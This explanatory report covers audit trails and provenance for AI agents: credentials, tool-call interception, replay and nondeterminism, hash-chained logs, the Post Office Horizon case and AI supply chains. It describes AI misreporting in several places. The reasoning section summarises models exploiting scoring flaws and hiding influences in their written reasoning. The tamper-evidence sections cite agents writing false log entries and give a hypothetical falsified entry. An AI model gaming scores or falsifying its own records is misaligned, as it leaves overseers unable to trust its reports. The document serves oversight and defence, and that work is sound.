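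*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers three measures for showing where, why, how and by whom agents are used: identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. The deployer can generally see everything an agent produces, while a tool provider sees only the requests that reach its tool. Agents can also start other agents, and Chan and colleagues knew of no way to detect when one had done so. A deployer that doesn't record these launches could therefore have a detailed log that omits an entire participant.

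An ID also doesn't show whether the agent had permission. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed credential that names the agent, the person it acts for and the limits of its permission. An outside service could then check that it is dealing with an agent sent by a particular person, and that this person allowed the action. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that let people sign in to websites or give an app access to their calendar.

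The credential can also describe what the agent cannot do. In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal that treats it as able to use everything a doctor can. The agent reads only text, so it skips a specialist's video and attaches a standard warning, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had stated this limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

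Existing standards work less well when one agent delegates to another. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth 2.0 is designed for cases where a person consents at the time and permission passes only one step. Without changes to the standard, developers tend to let the agent reuse the person's token or give it a broad, long-lasting key. If the agent reuses the token, its actions may appear in the log as the person's. *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token that carries a verifiable chain of delegation.

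One proposal for such a chain, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), would require systems to check every link and forbid anyone to pass on more permission than they hold. If P₀ is the association's permission, P₁ the repairs agent's and P₂ the booking agent's, then:

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂

A repairs agent with a £500 limit could give the booking agent £150, but the booking agent could not then give a third agent £200.

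These checks are good at catching an agent that oversteps its authority, but much weaker against diffuse failures, in which everyone may stay within their authority. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) that individually authorised steps can add up to an outcome nobody approved. In the oxygen case, every credential would be valid and every limit respected.

### Joining the steps into one graph

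To find where a fault entered, an investigator has to follow information as well as authority. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C's PROV model to trace the information that agents use and produce. It records an agent's use of a tool as an activity linked to the data it used and produced. Each call to a language model is a separate activity, linked to its prompt, its response, and the model's name and settings. Developers mark a tool with one line of code and wrap the language model, and the software captures these records as the agent runs.

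The researchers applied it to a planned system for controlling a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. As the printer builds a part, sensors measure each layer, and a physics model predicts how different settings would affect the next layers. Another program scores the options, and an agent using GPT-4o picks one. The agent also considers its earlier choices, so one mistake could affect the rest of a part with thousands of layers.

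If the agent makes a strange choice at layer 2, an engineer can retrieve the exact prompt and response. She can also trace the choice back to the sensor readings and forward to the later layers. But in a loop like this, every later layer depends on layer 2, so the forward search returns all of them, whether or not the choice affected them. The graph shows her where to look, but she would still have to measure the metal to find out whether the choice made a difference.

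The demonstration used a workflow that imitated the planned one, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. Souza and colleagues did not report how much the recording slowed the system. This first version stored only the agent's ID and name, so it would need a separate record of the agent's authority.

### Checking whether a trace is good enough

Even a detailed trace can lack the one field a reviewer needs. Nian and colleagues set five conditions for a usable audit: the record must show what the agent did, cover the whole run, let someone check it against the rules, identify who was responsible, and be trustworthy. Their most practical idea is that checking a rule can have three results: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough evidence to tell.

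A rule might require a person to approve every booking before the agent confirms it. If no log entry has a field for approvals, the log can't show whether the agent complied, however many entries it contains. Nian and colleagues prove that, in general, nobody can determine from a log whether a rule was followed if every relevant entry lacks a field the rule needs. An organisation choosing its log fields should therefore consider its own rules as well as an investigator's likely questions.

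This works only for rules that a program can check, such as "obtain approval before booking." The oxygen case depends on a rule that a program can't check, "include everything important in the handover," so a person would have to read both messages.

#### The cost of recording every tool call

Nian and colleagues also report tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person, and records the decision with the call's inputs and result. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls. Few users would notice this, since a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

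Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set but also wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. If an agent makes 20 harmless calls during a task and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.988²⁰ ≈ 21 per cent

The 20 delays would add about a sixth of a second, but the agent would stop unnecessarily in roughly one task in five. The time people spend handling these stops could easily matter more than the delay. A company that wants only a record could log every call without blocking any, but it would lose the protection that blocking provides.

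These results need independent confirmation because the researchers tested their own tools and did not fully audit a deployed system. Aegis is also more reliable at recording which agent made a call than at recording the chain of agents that led to it. If agent A asks agent B to do something and the log records only B's call to an outside service, an investigator may never learn that A was involved.

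The same researchers have a method for recovering some of this when the logs are missing. Each agent's software slightly adjusts the agent's word choices according to a secret key, and an auditor with the keys looks for the resulting patterns. In tests with four to six agents, the method matched 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, it matched only about 22 to 24 per cent, far too few to decide who was responsible.

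The proposals cover different parts of the record.

| Proposal | What it records best | What it leaves open | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Which agents are in use, and who uses them | How to detect an agent that another agent started | Comparison of possible measures |
| South and colleagues | Who gave an agent authority, and its limits | What the agent did with that authority | Design and example uses |
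| Souza and colleagues | How data moved through prompts, tools and decisions | Whether the agent had permission | Demonstration on an imitation workflow |
| Nian and colleagues | Whether the record can answer an auditor's questions | The full chain of delegation | Tests of their own tools |

A deployer could combine them by giving each task an identifier that stays with it through every handover, and storing the agent's ID and permission with each step. The association could then trace one repair through both agents, as long as the contractor kept the identifier.

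### Running the same case again

With a complete trace, an investigator might replay the recorded case to see whether it gives the same result. The same input often produces different answers, even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token.

Computers round the numbers inside a model to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, if a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because the computer rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds up to 1,010.

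A server handles requests from many users in batches. Its chips may split up long sums differently depending on the batch size, so the rounding in one person's answer can depend on how busy the service is. The effect is usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks higher, and the model then continues its answer from a different token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the variation to the other requests a server receives, rather than to the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating the same multiplication on the same chip gave exactly the same result every time. A server that received the same set of requests would also give the same answers, but users can't control what others send.

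#### Eighty answers to one question

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

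In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a smaller model. They processed 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, the remaining text usually diverged almost at once.

The variation can affect facts and decisions as well as wording. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load on a server altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5 per cent. A loan applicant near a cut-off could conceivably get a different result because other customers were using the server heavily at the time.

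#### What repeatability costs

The fix is slower because the routines can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. Thinking Machines Lab timed a smaller model producing 1,000 answers on one chip. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55, and a version with an improved routine took 42. Later work reduced the slowdown in SGLang, a popular program for serving models, as LMSYS reported in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

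| Source | Test | Cost of repeatable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 answers on one chip | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| LMSYS | Average of offline tests | 34.35% slower |
| Gond and colleagues | One request in a batch of 11 needs repeatability | Whole batch drops from 931 to about 415 tokens per second |
| Xin and colleagues | Two models on four chips, with tuned settings | 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual time per token |

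These tests used different models and workloads, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Xin and colleagues also tested the built-in repeatable modes of two serving programs and found them 1.67 to 10.3 times slower than standard settings. Their own method keeps more of the fast routines but fixes the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. Gond and colleagues let the model write at full speed, then recheck only the requests that need a repeatable answer. If a recheck gives a different result, the system returns to the last matching token and continues from there.

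With the smaller slowdowns, an organisation could reasonably use repeatable settings for decisions that seriously affect people, such as loans or benefits, but slowing down every casual chat makes less sense. LMSYS recommended SGLang's repeatable settings mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

#### What an exact replay needs

Xin and colleagues write the output as a function:

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

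Here x is the prompt and s is the seed, a number that fixes the random choices when the temperature is above zero. M is the model's code and weights, D is the serving software, chips and their arrangement, and T is the settings chosen in advance. B is everything that depends on the batch. A repeatable system gives the same y for any B, so an exact replay needs only the other items. *Vosti* (2026) aims to prove this property under stated assumptions, not just test for it.

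A company that rents a model over the internet usually knows the prompt and perhaps the seed, but the provider controls the software and chips and may change either without changing the model's public name. The company should therefore save each answer when it arrives rather than count on reproducing it later.

An agent is harder to replay because its tools act on the world. Rerunning the booking agent with live tools would search a calendar that has since changed and might book a second visit. The investigator should instead use a copy of the system that can't contact anyone and give the agent the saved tool results.

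#### Recording a decision without reproducing it

A trace can be accurate even if nobody can reproduce the result. Suppose a customer's saved answer was one of the eight in 1,000 that said "New York City". If the service varied in the same way later and each run was independent, the chance of not seeing that wording in 100 replays would be:

0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 45 per cent

If a system gives a particular answer in about 0.8 per cent of runs, an investigator would need about 373 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. An investigator who tried ten runs, didn't see the answer, and accused the customer who reported it of inventing it would be making a bad mistake. Repeated runs are better evidence of how often a result occurs than of whether it occurred on a particular day.

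A perfectly repeatable repairs agent would omit the oxygen machine every time it received that message, but replaying the error would not by itself explain it. Exact replay does make experiments easier to interpret, because an investigator can change one part of the input and know that the batch did not cause any difference in the answer.

### What written reasoning can prove

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a trace can save it. At step 5, the repairs agent might have written, "Section 3 treats partial power loss as routine, so three working days is correct." Souza and colleagues give an example search that retrieves the model's response to show the reasoning behind an agent's choice. The text shows what the model wrote, but something the model didn't mention may have affected the answer.

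*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. In another experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in a task's scoring in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most settings they mentioned the exploit less than 2 per cent of the time.

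Those models are old now, and their rates are not estimates for current ones. Researchers planted the hints in the test, so the rates also don't show how often reasoning omits an important influence in ordinary work. But the results do show why an investigator shouldn't assume that something had no influence because the reasoning leaves it out. The tenant's empty medical field may have influenced the summary even if the agent's reasoning never mentions it.

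More detailed traces do not remove this problem. In 2026, Nian and colleagues noted that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer those dependencies. A link from the repair rules to the agent's answer proves that the software supplied the rules, but the rules may not have changed the answer.

The saved reasoning may also be incomplete for ordinary reasons, such as the product setting that kept it out of Claude Code's transcripts. A trace should therefore record whether the reasoning is complete, shortened or unavailable.

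Written reasoning is still worth saving because it can suggest what to test. If the agent cited section 3, an investigator could run the case many times with that section and many times without it. A change in how often the agent chose the three-day wait would be much better evidence that the section influenced the decision than the agent's citation of it.

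## Keeping the record from being altered, and checking that it is true

An investigator who reruns the repairs agent with and without section 3 has to trust that the saved trace is the one the software wrote that Monday. By then, the association, the contractor and their suppliers may all have something to lose from what it shows. An honest administrator might also have changed it, perhaps by restoring a server from a backup. Cryptography can expose most such changes with little computation, but it can't show that an entry was true when it was written, which takes other kinds of checking.

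### A chain of three entries

The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose guards against edits with a hash chain. To make an entry's hash, the software combines the entry's content with the hash of the entry before it and computes a fingerprint of the two together:

hₙ = H(contentₙ, hₙ₋₁)

H is SHA-256, a standard hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word GENESIS instead. Here are three entries from the oxygen case, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

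| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, tenant reports dead sockets and an oxygen machine | GENESIS | 5b1e |
| 2 | 09:05, message to contractor: partial power loss, flat 14, three working days | 5b1e | 7d20 |
| 3 | 09:20, M. Reid approves Thursday 10:00 | 7d20 | e94a |

Suppose someone at the association later adds "oxygen machine" to entry 2, so that the contractor seems to have ignored a warning. A checking program recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets c3f8, but the file has 7d20, so the program reports a mismatch. If that person also replaces 7d20 with c3f8 in entry 2, entry 3 still has 7d20 as its previous hash, and the program reports the mismatch there.

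The editor can get past this check by updating entry 3 as well. She replaces its previous hash with c3f8 and computes a new hash for the entry, 1a66. The program then finds no inconsistency in the file. She needs no password or key, because anyone can run SHA-256, and a laptop can rehash a million short entries in seconds. A hash chain alone therefore detects careless edits and disk errors, but not changes by someone who can rewrite the whole file.

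Deleting the end of the file is even easier. Without entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, and the supervisor's approval has disappeared. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but replaying a bare chain does not detect entries missing from the end. It detects only those missing from the middle or from the start, where the first remaining entry would not have GENESIS as its previous hash. Their checking program also reports how many events it checked. Here it would report two events and no mismatch, and an auditor would have to know from another source that there should be three.

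The latest entries in a chain can be lost by accident. If a server fails at noon and an engineer restores last night's backup, the morning's entries are gone, and the software adds new entries to the shortened chain without a visible break.

### Giving someone else the latest hash

Digital signatures, which developers already use for models, make a log harder to rewrite. If the logging software signs every entry with a private key, an editor without the key can't sign the entries she has recomputed. But the logging server needs the key to sign entries, so whoever administers that server can often use it too. Signing each entry separately also doesn't reveal whether entries have been deleted from the end of the log, because the remaining entries still have valid signatures.

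Giving a copy of the latest hash to someone outside the association deals with both problems. At 10:00, the association sends its auditor the hash e94a and the number of entries, three. If anyone later changes those entries, the third hash will no longer match the auditor's copy, and if anyone deletes the third entry, there will be no third hash to compare. The auditor can hold this evidence without seeing the tenant's message. Sending a hash every hour adds up to 8,760 hashes a year, or about 280 kilobytes.

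New entries are unprotected until the auditor receives the next hash. Someone who edits entry 2 at 09:40 can recompute the chain before the auditor has anything to compare it with. The interval between hashes should be shorter than the time people usually take to learn that something has gone wrong. In the oxygen case, the visit was three days away, so a daily hash would probably have been enough. A system whose mistakes are obvious within a minute needs a much shorter interval.

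The auditor's hash shows that the file has changed, but it can't restore the original. For that, the association needs a backup that a different administrator controls. If the backup's hash matches the auditor's and the live file's doesn't, the investigator knows to use the backup.

### Proving one entry without showing the rest

To confirm that the auditor's hash covers entry 2 in a chain like this, the tenant's lawyer has to recompute the hash of every later entry it covers. The association would therefore have to show her other tenants' messages. If the auditor's hash covers a million entries, she would need to see nearly all of them.

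A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For four entries, the calculation is:

```
A  = H(entry 1)      B  = H(entry 2)
C  = H(entry 3)      D  = H(entry 4)
AB = H(A, B)         CD = H(C, D)
root = H(AB, CD)
```

The auditor holds only the root. The association gives the lawyer entry 2 and two hashes, A and CD. The lawyer hashes entry 2 to get B, combines it with A to get AB, and combines that with CD. If the result matches the auditor's root, entry 2 was in the log in exactly that form, and she has not had to read anyone else's messages.

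This is called an inclusion proof, and it needs only one more hash each time the log doubles in size. For a million entries:

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9, so 20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

A Merkle tree also allows a short proof that today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. An auditor who kept yesterday's root can use this proof to detect a deletion without downloading the log. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, relies on both kinds of proof.

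The tree has the same basic weakness as the chain. Anyone who can rewrite all the entries can also compute a new root, so someone outside still has to keep the old one.

### Where to keep the record

Ojewale and colleagues describe three arrangements but give no prices, so the costs below are only a rough ranking.

| Arrangement | Cost | Whom outsiders must trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
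| In-house store that blocks changes for a set period | Lowest: mostly ordinary storage | The company, and any administrator who can switch off the block | The company replaces the whole record |
| In-house store, with hashes sent to an outside timestamp service | Slightly more; some services are free | The company for the content, the service for the dates | The company keeps two logs and has both stamped |
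| Shared ledger run by a neutral party | Highest: an operator, agreed rules, and work by every member | The operator, and each member for its own entries | A member submits false entries |

A timestamp shows that a hash existed by a certain time, but not whether it was the only one stamped. A company could keep a tidier log beside the real one, have both stamped every hour, and later produce whichever suited it. An auditor who accepts exactly one hash an hour, and keeps the hashes in order, prevents this without a shared ledger. A timestamp also sets only the latest time an entry could have been written. If an entry about a message from 09:05 is stamped at 10:00, someone could have written the entry as late as 09:59.

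For the housing association, a locked in-house store and an hourly hash sent to the auditor should be enough. A shared ledger makes more sense when several companies contribute to the same decisions and none accepts the others' records. They would probably argue about who pays, as brokers and exchanges did over the Consolidated Audit Trail, although a ledger holding only hashes and short summaries would be much smaller than that system.

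### A sealed entry can still be false

All these methods compare a record with an earlier version of itself, so they test whether it has been altered, but not whether its entries are accurate or the log is complete.

Suppose the repairs agent writes its own log, and at 09:05 it falsely enters "Told the contractor about the oxygen machine." The software hashes the entry and the auditor receives the hash. Nobody can then change the entry without the auditor being able to detect it, but the entry is still false. AI agents wrote false entries in a 2026 incident, so log designers have to allow for this. False entries also have more ordinary causes, such as a clock that runs an hour slow or a form that fills in "approved" by default.

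If the software never captured an event, there is no record of it to check. If the supervisor phoned the contractor at 09:15 and nobody logged the call, every hash in the chain would still be correct.

The best check on accuracy is a record that somebody else made. The contractor's copy of the 09:05 message would expose the false entry at once. When there are too many entries to compare, an auditor can take a random sample. If 1 per cent of entries are false, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 299 is:

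1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 95 per cent

As with sampled conversations, this will rarely catch a single false entry about one person, so the auditor should also check any entry that someone disputes.

Counting requests can show whether the log is missing entries. If the association's network passed 10,000 requests to the agent on Monday and the log has 9,920, 80 are missing, though the count doesn't show which ones. Staff can also send test requests and check whether the log records them correctly. The software can write an entry every minute even when nothing happens, so that a longer gap means the logging stopped. None of these checks would reveal the supervisor's phone call, because it never went through the system.

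### Post Office Horizon

For years, British courts treated a computer system's inaccurate accounts as accurate. In 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many of the branches. Horizon's records showed shortfalls in their accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft and fraud. The Solicitors Journal's *reimagining access to justice in a digital age* counts more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Some went to prison or lost everything they had, and some took their own lives.

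#### Why the courts believed it

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in court in England and Wales to prove that the computer was working properly. According to the UK government, since Parliament repealed that section, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is explicit evidence that it was not. The Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for the change in 1999, in response to a consultation by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform.

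Subpostmasters could rebut the presumption only in theory. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal* argues that the effects of Horizon's bugs weren't visible from the counter, so the people on trial had no way to produce the evidence they needed. Only the Post Office, which was prosecuting them, and its supplier could have looked for that evidence.

A hash chain would not have helped the subpostmasters, because it preserves false entries as well as true ones. Suppose a branch receives £2,000 in cash and a fault records the delivery twice. The accounts now show £2,000 more than the safe holds, and the subpostmaster appears to have taken it. The chain would protect both entries, and an expert could truthfully tell the jury that nobody had altered them. To find the error, someone would have to compare the accounts with the delivery receipts.

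#### What the judge and the inquiry found

In December 2019, in a civil case brought by subpostmasters, Mr Justice Fraser concluded that software errors in Horizon could have caused the apparent shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, so both the accuracy and the integrity of Horizon's records were open to doubt. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, on the research blog Bentham's Gaze, treats the convictions as proof that the Law Commission was wrong to expect the presumption to work fairly.

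The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. But the Post Office kept insisting that the data were always accurate.

The Horizon case is not a pure example of a diffuse failure, because some of the people involved were culpable. The programmers who introduced the bugs may have made ordinary mistakes, but others chose to prosecute based on the results and to resist every challenge. Computer Weekly reports that some employees signed statements of truth that were untrue. The Post Office also spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to the magazine's article *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The article also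 describes a continuing police investigation. Better logs would have helped the subpostmasters only if somebody had forced the Post Office to hand them over.

For some people, the records may be hard to find. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which ran on separate computers and floppy disks. Lord Beamish, who campaigns for its users, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had no information on Capture when he first raised the matter, so campaigners pieced the details together themselves. In October 2026, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced an independent investigation into the software that came before Horizon. It also said that over £1.7 billion in compensation for Horizon had been paid to more than 14,000 people (*New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*).

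#### Where reform stands

The government began to reconsider the presumption in January 2025 with a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. A year later, campaigners tried to amend a bill already before Parliament. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law-reform charity JUSTICE, supported an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence.

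The Lords debated a redrafted version on 10 March 2026, and it drew support from more than one party (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Lord Keen, a Conservative, said the need to remove the presumption was now clear. After meeting the minister, Lord Arbuthnot expected her to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases, instead of through legislation. Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked how defendants could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence against them.

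The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, has considered a draft. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* mention the potentially severe consequences of having to establish, in every case with computer evidence, that the computer worked correctly. That is a serious objection, since so many prosecutions now include phone records, emails or camera footage. The committee approved the draft, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate.

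The draft is meant to make parties comply with existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, so it would not abolish the presumption. The committee's wider changes in June, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly came into force on 5 October and deal mainly with other matters, such as sentencing and support for witnesses. As of late 2026, the presumption looks likely to remain in place after the reform that the scandal prompted.

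A sensible compromise would be for courts to keep the presumption for records that nobody disputes, but require a party relying on a disputed record to disclose the system's known faults, its recent changes, and who could edit the data. Under this rule, prosecutors would not have to prove that every phone worked, and the subpostmasters would have received much of the information they lacked.

AI makes the presumption harder to defend, because a model can work as its developers intended and still be wrong. The skin-cancer detector with 94 per cent accuracy is still "operating correctly" when it misses a tumour. A court that presumes only that the detector was working therefore has little evidence that a particular patient's result was correct.

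### Keeping the log out of the system's hands

Fujitsu supplied Horizon, could change its data, and provided witnesses who told courts that it was reliable. The repairs agent that writes its own log is in a similar position on a smaller scale. In both cases, the remedy is to keep the system from controlling its own record.

For the association, this means putting a separate program between the agent and its tools, as Aegis does, and having that program write the log. The agent should have no permission to edit entries, delete them or change the logging settings. The signing key should be on a different machine, under an administrator who doesn't run the agent.

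Some facts can come only from the agent, such as the reason it gives for a decision. The log can include them as long as each entry identifies its source:

```
09:05  copied by the logging program
       Message to contractor: "Partial power loss, flat 14,
       three working days."
09:05  stated by the agent
       "Told the contractor about the oxygen machine."
```

An investigator can see the contradiction immediately. If the log held only the agent's statement, she would have no reason to doubt it until she asked the contractor.

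The log will still omit messages if the agent can reach the contractor by another route, such as an email account that someone forgot to disconnect. The association should block every other route and periodically compare its message count with the contractor's.

The same rule applies between companies. If the agent's provider keeps the only log, the association will have to ask the provider for evidence about the provider's own product, much as the subpostmasters depended on the Post Office. The association can avoid this by collecting its own copy of the log as the agent works, or at least an hourly hash of it, before anyone has a reason to refuse.

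## Passing records between organisations

An hourly copy of the provider's log would cover only the housing association's dealings with that one company. The association's repairs agent probably depends on several others, such as the developer of the underlying model, the cloud company that runs it, and the contractor whose booking agent arranges visits. Each keeps records for its own purposes, and the association has no contract with some of them. An investigator tracing a fault from one company to the next may be unable to get the next company's records, even if they are complete.

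### Why no company sees the whole chain

Each company that helps to build or run an AI system knows something different about it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) says that developers understand their models' limits and known failures, but don't know how customers will use them. Companies that adapt a model for a particular job are closer to the harm, but are often smaller and less technically capable. The business that uses the system best understands the consequences of a mistake, but may never hear about faults that others found earlier. The recipient of the result, such as a tenant, had no part in producing it.

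Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a warning may not reach the user. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, it may not realise it has created a risk, or the risk may come from combining several companies' work and appear only in use. In the boiler case, passing documents between the provider and the association would have helped only if someone had considered the untested gas faults and the closed phone line together.

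*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that AI services make the problem of many hands worse. A software company used to build other firms' components into its own product. With an AI service, the customer sends data to the provider's servers and gets an answer back. The provider runs the component, can change it, and holds the log. Even a home thermostat may rely on a weather service that takes readings from other organisations' thermometers.

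Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what one company can see. A company usually knows its own suppliers and customers but much less about theirs. They mention exam-monitoring software, sold to universities, that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition. A student the software wrongly flagged would complain to the university, which might not know Amazon was involved. The links between companies also change constantly, so a list of suppliers made at purchase may be wrong by the time of the failure.

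Some companies also have far more control over what the others can find out. In one of Cobbe and colleagues' diagrams, a single company provides the infrastructure for one AI service, supplies another AI service, and hosts the finished application. Large providers offer smaller customers standard contracts and arrange their services to keep control while limiting their legal risk. A small customer therefore learns roughly what the provider chooses to tell it.

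This argument is about the structure of the industry and doesn't measure how often that structure causes investigations to fail. Cobbe and colleagues also say they offer no concrete technical or organisational remedies. But the concentration they describe could make a remedy easier to introduce. If a few providers take part in most chains, better records at those providers would help many customers.

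### Following one decision across several companies

Two of the same researchers had earlier suggested what the records should contain. In *Decision Provenance* (2018), Jatinder Singh, Jennifer Cobbe and Chris Norval proposed recording a decision's inputs, the decision itself and its downstream effects, across every system involved. The W3C's PROV model offers a format for recording how these are linked, while decision provenance involves tracing the links across organisations.

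The downstream effects are easy to neglect. Suppose the contractor reports each job to the association's maintenance planner, and the planner delays rewiring the tenant's building because its records show only "routine" faults. Tracing the inputs to the late visit would explain why the electrician came on Thursday, but someone would have to trace the mistake's effects to discover that it had also delayed the rewiring.

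In practice, each message between companies needs an identifier that both sides save:

```
association   sent       message 7f31   to contractor
contractor    received   message 7f31   from association
contractor    booked     visit 220      because of 7f31
contractor    reported   visit 220      to maintenance planner
```

The trail ends as soon as one company drops the identifier. If each company passes it on 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it survives four handovers is:

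0.9⁴ ≈ 66 per cent

A company near the end of a long chain can therefore keep excellent records and still be unable to connect them to the beginning.

### A public map of the industry

An investigator also has to know which companies to ask. A bill of materials may name a model inside a product but not the cloud company or the firm that labelled the data. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) presents a public map of such relationships between organisations.

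The collection began with 36 companies and organisations that provide large models. A program searched Google for each of them, one month at a time, from November 2022 onwards. It saved news articles, press releases and company blogs, and a language model extracted statements about who supplied, financed, owned or worked with whom. By October 2026, the collection had more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. Each relationship has a date and a link to its source, so a reader can check whether the language model extracted it correctly.

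On the map, an arrow runs from a supplier to its customer. Anyone who learns of a fault at one company can follow the arrows to find others the fault might affect. The arrows sometimes form loops, for example when one company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. No company in such a loop is clearly upstream of the others, so an investigator can't simply work back to a starting point.

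Cen and colleagues describe an industry in which resources and control are concentrated at the top while use spreads quickly at the bottom. They examine the most central companies and possible chokepoints, where many organisations depend on a few. But they began their search with large model providers and acknowledge that their coverage is densest around them, so those companies would look somewhat central even if the industry were less concentrated.

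The map is much less detailed elsewhere. Of the roughly 9,700 organisations in the data, only 4,520 appear in three or more rows. The map also leaves out private deals. It might help a regulator work out whom a fault at a large provider could affect, but it would probably miss a housing association's purchase of a repair system, which is unlikely to produce a press release.

### Documents that the law requires

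Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own duties. The provider must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and publish a summary of the training content.

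Only the company that builds the repair system has a right to the documentation, so the association would depend on that company to pass on anything important. Publishers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The repair system's provider downloaded an open base model, so it might have had no right to the documentation.

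Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then give that company the necessary information, though it can still protect its trade secrets. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

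The AI Omnibus postponed Article 25, along with other rules, to December 2027 at the earliest. Both articles also deal mostly with how a system works in general. Someone investigating a single answer needs the trace of that answer, and neither article gives a customer a clear right to it.

### What a contract can add

A contract can be more specific. The association could require its provider to save the model version and a request identifier for every decision, keep them for two years, and announce changes in advance. After a complaint, the provider would have to preserve the relevant trace at once and hand over a copy within, say, five working days. These duties should continue after the contract ends, since a tenant may complain about a provider that the association has replaced.

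The provider would also have to demand the same from its own suppliers. A contract binds only the parties who sign it, so the association couldn't enforce the clause against the cloud company. If any supplier in the chain refuses, the companies below it lose the benefit.

Small customers often can't negotiate these clauses when the provider offers a standard contract. Several housing associations buying together might do better. Even a good clause can be slow to enforce, because a provider that expects a claim may argue about the clause rather than hand over the record.

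### Signed pointers

A company that won't share a record may still be willing to confirm that it has one. It can do this with a signed pointer, a short statement that identifies a record without revealing what is in it. With invented values, it might look like this:

```
record       trace for message 7f31
held by      provider of the repairs agent
hash         b82c...
created      Monday, 08:06 UTC
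keep until   two years after creation
signature    provider
```

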